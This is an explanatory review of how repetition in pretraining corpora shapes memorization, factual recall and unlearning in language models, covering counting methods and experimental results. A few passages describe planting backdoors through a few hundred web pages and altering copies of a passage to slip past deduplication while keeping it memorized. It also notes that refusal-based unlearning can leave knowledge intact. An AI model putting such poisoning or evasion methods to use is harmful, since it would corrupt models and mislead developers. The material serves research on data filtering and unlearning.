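# How repetition in pretraining data governs what language models learn and what unlearning can remove

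## Repetition, memorization and unlearning: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word that might come next, picks one, and repeats this until it has produced an answer. It learns to do this from a *corpus*, a collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code that can run to trillions of words. Some of this material appears once and some millions of times, which strongly affects what the model learns. The model may reproduce a passage word for word if the corpus contains hundreds of copies of it, while a fact from a single obscure page may leave no detectable trace.

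To build a capable model, developers need to know how much text on a subject is enough to teach it. If they want the model to lack some piece of knowledge, such as a private person's address or a recipe for a chemical weapon, they need to know how few documents would be enough to teach it and whether they can remove it afterwards. The evidence on both questions is limited. Most controlled experiments use models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the largest models in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, also notes that public information about the training data of leading models is patchy. Outsiders can therefore count copies directly only in the corpora of a few open models.

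### How a model learns from text

Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine how it predicts the next token from the text so far. They start out random, and *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, gives them useful values. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in the corpus. The *loss*, which measures how wrong each prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

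Repetition matters because those shifts are small. Training on a sentence once moves the parameters slightly towards reproducing it, and the updates from the next few billion tokens may undo the change. Each further copy pushes the parameters in the same direction again. An *exposure* is one occurrence of a given text or fact during training, in any wording. The narrower term *duplicate count* means the number of copies of the same text in the training data. If ten newspapers report an election result in their own words, the model gets ten exposures to the result, but each article has a duplicate count of one.

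A full pass through the corpus is an *epoch*, and a second epoch doubles the model's exposures to everything in it. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, documents a complete training run. The pretraining corpus held 5.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model went through it once, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped slightly short of one pass. Single passes may become less common. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have used up most of the high-quality public text and have begun to reuse it.

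Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue any text but has had little practice at being helpful. Olmo 3's developers next ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, which combined their best text with worked problems in mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. Then came *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant. It consisted of practice on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output. Building the base model took more than 90 percent of the computing. The later stages are brief, but they change the parameters last, so a document used in them can have a different effect than it would have had early in pretraining.

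### What a model takes from repetition

*Verbatim memorization* is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) gives the example of a model that recites the first act of *Hamlet*, which has many copies online. Researchers usually test for memorization by prompting the model with part of a passage, most often 50 tokens, and checking whether it reproduces the next 50 exactly. A single changed comma counts as failure, even though a human reader would say the model knew the passage. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) notes that accepting near-copies can double the amount of memorization found. The model's loss is a more sensitive sign, since it tends to be lower on a passage from the training data than on a comparable new one.

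*Factual recall* is the ability to state a fact in wordings the model was not trained on. A model that can recall the capital of Rhode Island should answer "Providence" however the user phrases the question. This ability becomes a privacy problem when the fact is somebody's phone number. A test for verbatim copying can miss the problem, because the model may give the number in a sentence that appears nowhere in the corpus. Factual recall also benefits from different training text than verbatim copying does. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies. Researchers also speak of a fact's *threshold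 frequency*, below which a model of a given size learns almost nothing of it.

A model can also learn a rule or a behaviour, which it then applies to cases it has never met. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about fifteen times the size of France, but the corpus studied mentions France about three times as often, and a model early in training tends to name whichever country it has seen more. This shortcut is hard to dislodge because it often gives the right answer. A sentence stating that Brazil is larger than France helps to weaken it, but one stating that the United States is larger than Luxembourg does not, because the shortcut gives the same answer. The *support frequency* of a rule is how often, per token, the training data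 shows the rule being followed where a competing pattern would predict something else. In models with 163 million parameters, Chan and colleagues found that the correct comparison emerged only above a critical density of examples.

A *backdoor* is a harmful behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training data. It appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, and otherwise the model acts normally.

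### Copies and share

Models generally memorize a passage more when the training data contains more copies of it. But the same number of copies can make up a larger or smaller share of the data. The *share* of some material is the fraction of all training tokens or documents that it makes up. Suppose that a 500-token passage occurs 100 times, for 50,000 tokens in all. That is one token in every 2 million in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, but one in 10 million in a corpus of 500 billion, although the model still trains on the passage 100 times. The larger corpus would need 500 copies to give the passage the same share as in the smaller one.

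| Size of corpus | Copies of the passage | Share of all tokens | Average distance between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 100 | 1 in 2 million | 1 billion tokens |
| 500 billion tokens | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 5 billion tokens |
| 500 billion tokens | 500 | 1 in 2 million | 1 billion tokens |

Memorization depends on more than the number of copies, which is the same in the first two rows. Wei and colleagues trained models on corpora of these two sizes with the same inserted texts, and memorization was weaker with the larger corpus. This may be because the model trains on five times as much other text between one copy and the next, as the right-hand column shows.

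A second epoch doubles the exposure count without changing the share. The same share can also result from very different counts. As Chudnovsky and colleagues point out, a developer who devotes a tenth of training to repeated text could be showing the model 1 percent of the corpus ten times or 0.01 percent of it a thousand times. An auditor who knows only the share cannot tell which of these happened.

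### Why the web is so uneven

People write a great deal about a few subjects and almost nothing about most others. Word counts in natural language follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law, in which a few words are extremely common and a long tail of words appear only once or twice. In the corpus behind the OLMo-2 models, Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China, about 65 times as many as the 6.8 million mentions of Luxembourg. Luxembourg is still mentioned far more often than subjects in the tail. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, groups the people, places and things in Wikipedia by how often its pages link to them. Only 0.3 percent of these people, places and things are in the most-linked group.

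Some whole texts appear more often than others for a more mechanical reason, which is that computers copy them. The Olmo 3 developers list repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies of a page on several sites, and boilerplate as sources of duplication. After some initial cleaning they had 38.7 billion web documents, of which 67 percent were exact duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word English sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts 9 million appearances of a row of ten question marks in the same corpus.

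The size of a group of near-copies is a clue to the kind of text it contains. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, describes small groups as typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list that an organization edits over the years. Groups of 1,000 or more usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions.

Developers remove most of these duplicates before training, then add some repetition back. The K2-V2 team treated duplication as a rough sign of quality, so it gave web pages with two to five copies a weight of three in the training mix, and pages with more than 1,000 copies a weight of ten. The number of copies on the web is therefore a poor guide to the number the model sees. Deduplication also reduces the repetition of facts much less than the repetition of texts. It deletes the second copy of an article about China but keeps the thousands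 of other articles about China that different people wrote.

### Keeping knowledge out

*Data filtering* removes unwanted material from the corpus before training. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a small model that scores each document. Its *recall* is the fraction of the unwanted material that it catches. If a filter finds 950 of 1,000 hazardous documents, its recall is 95 percent, and the model trains on the other 50. Recall alone is not enough to judge a filter, because those 50 documents may be harmless or may be enough to teach the whole subject, depending on the relations between exposure and learning described above. A stricter filter will usually also discard more harmless text, such as ordinary biology.

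*Unlearning* changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and Neel and Chang describe how hard it is to apply that right to a model that has already learned from the data. The *forget set* contains the examples an unlearning method should remove, and the *retain set* contains those it should preserve.

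*Exact unlearning* is the strictest standard. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) defines it as making the unlearned model's outputs statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained from scratch without the forget set. The direct way to meet this standard is to delete the data and train again. One document's influence is spread over billions of parameters and mixed with the influence of everything else, and no one knows how to subtract it cleanly. But retraining is too expensive for companies to repeat for every deletion request. The original run for the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialized chips, which its developers price at $2.75 million, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

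Another exact method, which needs less compute, is to split the corpus into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only the models whose parts contain the data. Repetition removes much of this advantage. If 100 copies of a text are distributed at random among ten parts, every part will almost certainly contain at least one, and every model will need retraining.

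By definition, exact unlearning removes only the influence of particular documents, so a fact may survive in others. If 100 documents state a fact and the forget set lists 60 of them, a model retrained without those 60 can still learn the fact from the remaining 40.

Practical methods use *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing model with a short burst of further training, for example by raising the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set. This takes far less compute than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the result matches a retrained model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) distinguishes a looser "heuristic" kind, in which developers train the model to refuse requests for harmful information. A model that refuses may still hold the information. A *relearning test* checks for this by training the unlearned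 model a little more and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a model without that knowledge could acquire it, the method probably hid most of the knowledge instead of removing it.

### A developer's decisions

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot explain how to make a certain nerve agent. The developer first has to count the documents that give the procedure, separating copies of one text from independent accounts of the same facts. The next step is to predict what the model would learn if these documents stayed in the training data, including whether it could recite a protocol and whether it would know the key facts even if it could not. The answers depend on the model's size, and the developer also has to decide whether to base the prediction on the number of copies, their share of the training data, or when they appear in training. Rare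 behaviours need a separate prediction, since someone may have planted a backdoor in a few hundred web pages.

The forecasts determine how strict the filter should be. A recall of 95 percent may be enough if a few dozen stray documents would teach the model nothing, but if they would teach it the procedure, the developer has to remove more and lose some harmless chemistry. The developer then has to use unlearning to remove what the model learned from the documents the filter missed, and the number of times a fact appeared in the training data affects how hard it is to remove. The developer also has to test whether the removal lasts, because anyone who can download the parameters can train the model further. Before releasing the model, the developer must decide how far to trust forecasts that rest mostly on experiments with much smaller models.

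## Counting how often a text, fact or behaviour appears

A developer should count copies of a text to predict verbatim memorization, and statements of a fact in any wording to predict factual recall. A behaviour has no fixed wording, so the developer has to count the situations in the training text where it appears.

### Exact copies

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so researchers first build an index, usually a *suffix array*. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, so "banana" has six: "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". The suffix array lists their starting positions in alphabetical order of the suffixes, which for "banana" gives 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. The two suffixes that begin with "ana", at positions 4 and 2, are next to each other in the list. Likewise, all occurrences of a phrase in a corpus fall in one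 unbroken stretch of the list. A program finds the two ends of that stretch and gets the count from the distance between them.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build a search engine for open corpora. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine and 10 terabytes of disk. The engine counts a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. A sample query in the engine's *API Endpoint* documentation finds "University of Washington" 2,349,754 times in a corpus of that size.

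These counts are exact, but they include only identical strings, so they miss copies that differ by a typing error or a capital letter. The engine also matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" finds the word but not the letter inside "banana". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) avoids the second problem by indexing the raw text.

Lee and colleagues scanned the suffix array for adjacent suffixes that begin with the same 50 tokens, which let them find duplicates without choosing search strings in advance. They also looked for near-duplicate documents, using a method described below.

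| Corpus | Tokens inside a repeated 50-token passage | Documents with a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| RealNews (news articles) | 19.4% | 13.63% |
| C4 (web pages) | 7.18% | 3.04% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 2.76% | 0.39% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news commentary) | 0.76% | 4.86% |

The creators of RealNews and C4 had already removed some duplicates. LM1B has a low rate in the first column because 90 percent of its documents are shorter than 50 tokens and so cannot match. The choice of method can affect the measured rate even more. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) compared document fingerprints and marked about 0.7 percent of web documents as near-copies, while its substring matching on the longer documents found 21.67 percent of the data to be duplicated.

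Developers use the same tools to delete duplicates. The *Olmo 3* team began with the step that takes the least compute, deleting identical documents, which left 12.7 billion. Removing near-copies reduced the total to 9.8 billion. The team then used a suffix array to find and remove repeated passages, such as boilerplate, in the remaining documents, which left 9.7 billion. Because they ran this last step separately on 56 parts of the corpus, copies of a passage in different parts could survive. Predictions of what a model will memorize should use counts made after these deletions.

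A count of zero is limited evidence that a text is absent from the training data, because the count depends on how a match is defined. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 conference talk, points out that developers use different definitions. One rule checks for 50 shared characters, while the rule for Llama 3 checks for eight shared tokens. As the title suggests, a model can sometimes complete a passage that such a rule would class as absent. Near-copies in the training data are one possible reason.

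### Near-copies

The standard way to find near-copies is *MinHash*. It first breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. The *Jaccard similarity* of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two 100-word notices differ in one word. Each has 98 sequences, and the changed word affects three of them, so the notices share 95 of 101 distinct sequences and their similarity is 0.94.

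Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus is impossible, so MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function turns every sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), the report on a corpus of Somali web pages, repeats this with 64 hash functions and sorts the results into 16 bands of four. Two documents become candidates if they agree on all four numbers in at least one band. For documents with similarity *s*, the probability of this is

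1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶.

The chance that two documents become a candidate pair is about 12 percent for a similarity of 0.3, 64 percent for 0.5 and more than 99.9 percent for 0.8. The program then calculates the exact similarity of each candidate pair and treats the documents as duplicates if it is at least 0.8. Deduplication removed 113,896 of about 1.08 million documents.

A threshold of 0.8 can miss near-duplicates. If the two notices differed in ten evenly spaced words, they would share only 68 of 128 sequences, a similarity of 0.53, and the program would keep both.

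A model still learns from inexact copies of a text. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted 100-token passages and altered versions of them into training text, and continued the pretraining of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They then tested how well the models' predictions revealed which passages had been in the data. By comparing the results with those for exact copies, they calculated what fraction of an exact copy each altered copy was worth. A copy with 10 percent of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the two models for which they give figures. With half the tokens replaced, it was worth 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases, which they tested on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, were worth 0.13 to 0.34. Those that shared more word sequences with the original were worth more. Shared wording seems to matter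 much more than shared meaning for this kind of memorization, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch might differ.

These fractions could serve as weights for counting near-copies. Shilov and colleagues examined passages with about 1,000 exact copies each in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus from which developers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that such a passage had another 3,000 copies within ten edits, each equivalent to 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy. If the fractions simply add up, the total is equivalent to 2,800 to 3,400 exact copies, about three times what an exact search would find. The researchers chose heavily repeated passages, so the correction for an ordinary passage would probably be much smaller.

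Someone who wants a text to survive deduplication can exploit this gap. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) showed that changing four evenly spaced tokens in each copy of a 100-token passage is enough to avoid a 50-token matching rule, with little loss of memorization.

Counting near-copies as repeats can also overstate how often a fact appears. Wikipedia's articles on French communes follow one template, so the template appears thousands of times in the training data, but the details of a particular village may appear only once. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a single document matters by training 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data. For one templated notice about stock options, models that had trained on it predicted its tokens only 3.6 percentage points more accurately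 than models that had not, presumably because the models without it had trained on similar notices. For an unusual news release in capital letters, the gap was 65 points.

### Facts

A fact can appear in thousands of wordings, so researchers usually count *co-occurrences*, places where the subject and the answer appear close together. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) used infini-gram to count how often paired names, such as a country and its capital or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the 2.6-trillion-token pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo-7B. They then sorted the pairs into low-, medium- and high-frequency groups to test whether frequent facts are harder to unlearn.

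Counting the passages that mention both names in a fact includes many that do not state the fact. For example, a hotel address in Canberra, Australia, adds to the count for Canberra as the capital of Australia. The sentence "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is counted as evidence that Sydney is the capital. Short or common names produce more false matches. Almost any article about Stephen King contains the word "it", so it would match the title of his novel *It*.

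The count also misses passages that convey the fact. An article may name Canada once and say 300 tokens later that "its capital is Ottawa". A translation may spell both names differently. Another article may mention that Parliament and the foreign embassies are in Ottawa and leave the reader to infer that it is the capital. A wider window would catch some of these cases but also count more chance pairings.

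The search tool, infini-gram, also introduces error. When one of the names has more than 50,000 matches, it by default estimates the count from a random sample of documents. According to its documentation, this estimate can be zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil".

These errors matter less for a ranking than for an absolute count. The median pair in Krishnan and colleagues' high group had at least 100 times as many co-occurrences as the median pair in the low group, so only very uneven errors would reverse that order. A developer who wants to know whether a fact will appear 50 or 200 times in the training data needs a more accurate method.

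One improvement is to search for similar wordings. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) allows substituted, added and missing words, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. In the paper's example, "importance of the machine" has fewer than 200 exact matches, while "importance of machine" has 1,175. But this works on short phrases, and a full paraphrase may share almost no words with the query. *LMEnt* instead labels each mention in the corpus with the person, place or thing it refers to, so a search does not depend on how the writer spelled the name. This requires labelling the corpus before the search, and few pretraining corpora have such labels.

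### Behaviours

To count support for a behaviour, a developer has to define both the rule and the pattern that competes with it. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied the rule that a girl's name calls for "she", which competes with the pattern that "he" is more common overall. They counted a supporting case when "she" followed a feminine cue within 16 tokens. This happened about once every 600 tokens in TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories.

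The choice between "a" and "an" is easier to count because it only requires looking at two adjacent words. In the same corpus, "an" appears 485,862 times before a word that starts with a vowel, and "a" appears 20,731 times before such a word, a ratio of about 23 to 1.

Pronouns are harder to count, since a "she" near a girl's name may refer to her mother. The counter also recognized only names that were single tokens. In the web corpus that Li and Sreedhar used for comparison, the girls' names on their list were split into several tokens, so the counter found no cases for them. The few remaining cues gave an estimate of 6.94 to 1 in favour of the rule. A simpler count of adjacent tokens gave 0.46 to 1, with 4,547 cases for the rule and 9,908 against. The choice of counter therefore changed which side had more evidence, and Li and Sreedhar used support frequency to predict whether a model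 would keep the rule.

Behaviours such as flattery or admitting uncertainty are even harder to count. No list of words identifies them reliably, so people or another model would have to judge the passages, and their mistakes would affect the count.

### From copies to exposures

The developer still has to convert corpus counts into exposures by multiplying the copies left in each source after cleaning by the number of times training goes through that source, then adding up the results. In one of Krishnan and colleagues' experiments, small models trained for 100 epochs on invented biographies. Some people had ten versions of their biography, so the models had about 1,000 exposures to each of those people's biographies and about 100 to each other person's.

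*Upsampling*, or deliberately repeating chosen material, can shrink differences in how often texts appear as well as enlarge them. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists a set of weights like K2-V2's. With these weights, a page with 50 copies on the web appears five times in training and a page with 500 copies appears eight times, so a tenfold difference shrinks to 1.6-fold.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the totals can differ. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model was trained on the fact that Ada Thorne designed the Velden Bridge (both fictional).

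| What the auditor counts | Illustrative total |
|---|---|
| The exact sentence "The Velden Bridge was designed by Ada Thorne" | 40 |
| Both names within 200 tokens | 900 |
| Co-occurrences that really state the fact | about 540 |
| The same, plus paraphrases and translations that lack one of the names | about 840 |
| Exposures during training | about 2,080 |

To get the third total, the auditor reads a random 100 of the 900 co-occurrences and finds that 60 state the fact, which suggests that about 540 of the 900 do. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be between 450 and 630. A search for pronouns, nicknames and foreign spellings then finds 300 more statements, which raises the estimate to 840. Suppose that 100 of these 840 come from an encyclopedia that the developer included three times, and that training ran for two epochs. The number of exposures is then (740 + 3 × 100)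 × 2 = 2,080.

To predict whether the model can recite the sentence, the auditor should start from the 40 exact copies, which make 80 exposures over two epochs if none are in the encyclopedia, and add a fraction for each near-copy. The better estimate is 2,080 for predicting whether the model can name the bridge's designer.

### When the corpus is closed

Outsiders cannot make any of these counts for most leading models, so they use popularity as a substitute. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote questions of graded difficulty using the number of web pages that mention a subject, its Wikipedia page views and, for researchers, citation counts. Each measure differs slightly from training frequency. For instance, a celebrity scandal can multiply an article's page views without adding much text to the web.

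Citation counts seem a natural proxy for how often an academic paper appears in training data, because each citation usually puts the authors and title into another reference list. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 computer science references and found that they were more accurate for highly cited papers, and almost word-for-word correct above about 1,000 citations. This supports using citations to rank papers, but does not establish how many copies of a reference 1,000 citations represent, because some citing papers may be behind paywalls and the developer may have stripped out reference lists. Citations are an even weaker proxy for people. Li found that models could respond entirely differently to two researchers with similar citation counts, and often failed to recognize those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

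Researchers can check a proxy by comparing it with counts from available text. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compares the citation counts of 6,048 papers with their Google search hits and occurrences in training corpora. Such a comparison cannot show what a particular company deleted, upsampled or repeated over several epochs.

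## Predicting word-for-word memorization from the number of copies

The number of copies it takes for a model to memorize a passage depends on the passage, the size of the model, and the test for memorization. Some tests detect memorization after far fewer copies than others.

### Measures of memorization

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured *extraction* in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains some *k*-token string *p* directly followed by *s*, and the model outputs *s* when prompted with *p* using *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

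A *loss difference* between passages from the training data and similar new ones can reveal memorization too weak for extraction to detect. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.2 to 0.4, while some other token has a probability of 0.5. The loss falls from 1.6 to 0.9, but greedy decoding still picks the wrong token, so extraction fails.

*Membership inference* means guessing whether a passage was in the training data, usually from the model's loss on it. Researchers score the guesses with the AUC, which for a loss-based method is the probability that a random passage from the training data has a lower loss than a random passage that was not in it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

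These measures can give different results for the same passages. Wei and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, using Wikipedia passages they had inserted into the corpus. Four copies were enough to change the loss significantly. When they instead gave the model the first 50 tokens and required the next 100 to match exactly, they found an effect only at 16 copies.

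### Early results on copies, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues studied the four models of the GPT-Neo family, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. A random sample would have contained too few heavily repeated passages, so for each sequence length they drew 1,000 sequences from each of many narrow ranges of copy count, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861 copies. They then prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence.

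The fraction of sequences that Carlini and colleagues could extract rose *log-linearly* with the number of copies, meaning that each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. Model size and prompt length had similar effects. A model with ten times as many parameters memorized 19 percentage points more of the sample. The largest model completed 33 percent of the sequences when the prompt was 50 tokens long and 65 percent when it was 450. These percentages are high because the sample contained so much repeated text. For the Pile as a whole, they estimated that at least 1 percent was extractable from the largest model.

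Some of these completions could have been good guesses, so the paper ran the same test on GPT-2, a family of models trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Memorization followed the number of copies less regularly in other models. T5 models learn to fill in deleted words instead of continuing a text. A 3-billion-parameter T5 model memorized 3.5 percent of sequences with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size memorized 53.6 percent. T5 was also more likely to memorize sequences with 138 to 158 copies than those with 159 to 196, apparently because the less repeated group was mostly blank space. Even a 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's training data only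 partly overlapped with the Pile, and its developers had removed duplicates, so the number of copies in the Pile was a poor indicator of how often OPT had seen a sequence.

A trend in averages also does not identify which passages a model will memorize. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict this for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same family that was trained on the same data in the same order. The larger model memorized 93 percent of the sequences that the smaller one did, but these made up only 55 percent of all the sequences it memorized. A version of the larger model saved about a sixth of the way through training identified only half of the sequences that the finished model memorized. A developer can therefore use a smaller model or a shorter training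 run to confirm that a passage is at risk, but not to show that it is safe.

### The Hubble experiments

Many of the passages that are copied often on the web are licences or boilerplate, which may be easier to memorize regardless of the number of copies. Wei and colleagues designed Hubble to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the type of text by assigning the number of copies at random. They collected book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, and inserted each text into the corpus 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Smaller collections used only some of these counts. To make the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the chosen texts.

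In the main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model with the inserted texts and one without. They also varied when the copies appeared, which affects memorization as well.

The table gives membership-inference scores for the two models trained on 500 billion tokens with the inserted texts. The scores are based on loss alone and compare texts inserted the stated number of times with texts never inserted. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models.

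| Copies | Books, 1B model | Books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | MMLU, 1B model | MMLU, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

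The 8-billion-parameter model trained without the insertions scored between 0.459 and 0.545 on the same groups of texts, which shows how much scores can vary by chance. All the scores for a single copy fall within that range, so this test gives little evidence that either model trained with the insertions memorized a text that appeared once in its training data. The larger of those two models needed fewer copies. On book passages, it reached the same score with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64.

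MinK%++, a more complex method that focuses on the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, usually did better when there were few copies. For book passages with four copies, it raised the larger model's score from 0.556 to 0.620.

A single copy did have an effect in other tests. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a question with its answer raised accuracy on three of the test sets. But what the models learned was closely tied to the wording. WinoGrande, another test set, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. After training on one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen.

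The invented biographies followed a template with a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and identification number. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy after just 16 copies. This is the easiest case for the model and the least realistic privacy attack, because the attacker must already know almost everything about the person. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name.

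The models could often complete an email address from a short prompt. They could complete an identification number when given all the preceding text, but when given only the name, they produced a generic sentence. A failed extraction attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized the information.

### Why equal counts give unequal memorization

Predictable text is easier to reproduce. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training two versions of each of several partly trained Pythia models, adding new 256-token passages to the data of only one. They also used passages with their tokens shuffled. After a single exposure, a 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one.

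The 12-token figure comes from training with 128 sequences per batch, while Pythia's original pretraining used 1,024. Memorization after one exposure fell as batches grew, so Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller could memorize an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

Some passages appear to be exceptions. Among the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized from its original training data, 6 percent seemed to occur less than once in 5 million examples. Huang and colleagues read these sequences and found that 54 percent followed a template whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt. Another 21 percent had copies that the count had missed because their spacing, punctuation or wording differed. The rest were regular patterns, such as number series, or combinations of common phrases. In some cases, the model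 could already complete the sequence before seeing it in training.

To study how models recite memorized passages, researchers replaced part of a model's internal representation of the prompt with one taken from random text during recitation. Many of the tokens that followed did not change, especially later in the passage. The model seems to produce these tokens by ordinary prediction from the words just before them, so it has to memorize only part of the passage to recite all of it.

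The evidence on redundancy, meaning how much of a text is predictable from the rest, is less clear. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Frequency* that about 79 percent of the memorized sequences they studied in Pythia models had low redundancy. This is a correlation, and their abstract also describes more redundant content as more memorable. A book's popularity seems to matter little. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better, since other web pages discuss and quote them, but found no noticeable difference in the smaller Hubble model and only a slight one in the larger.

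The position of a passage can matter more. A model's *context window* is the longest stretch of text it can process at once. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. The data included book excerpts that exactly filled the 8,192-token window, in groups of 500, with each group appearing between 1 and 128 times. Given a prompt taken from the first 50 tokens, no model exactly reproduced the next 50 after fewer than eight exposures. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of the 500 excerpts.

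Recall fell sharply when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens later in the excerpt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on the first tokens in the window as a cue. Their result also complicates the earlier finding about prompt length. Short prompts worked best in the two smaller models when they began at the start of the window, and longer prompts helped only when they began later. An auditor who tries a single prompt from the middle of a document could miss a passage that the model can recite from the beginning.

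### Copies that arrive later in training

A model also memorizes a passage more easily after longer training. Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of Pythia models saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. With the same number of exposures, the later versions memorized longer stretches, even of the shuffled passages. A 2.8-billion-parameter model memorized more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter one after 40.

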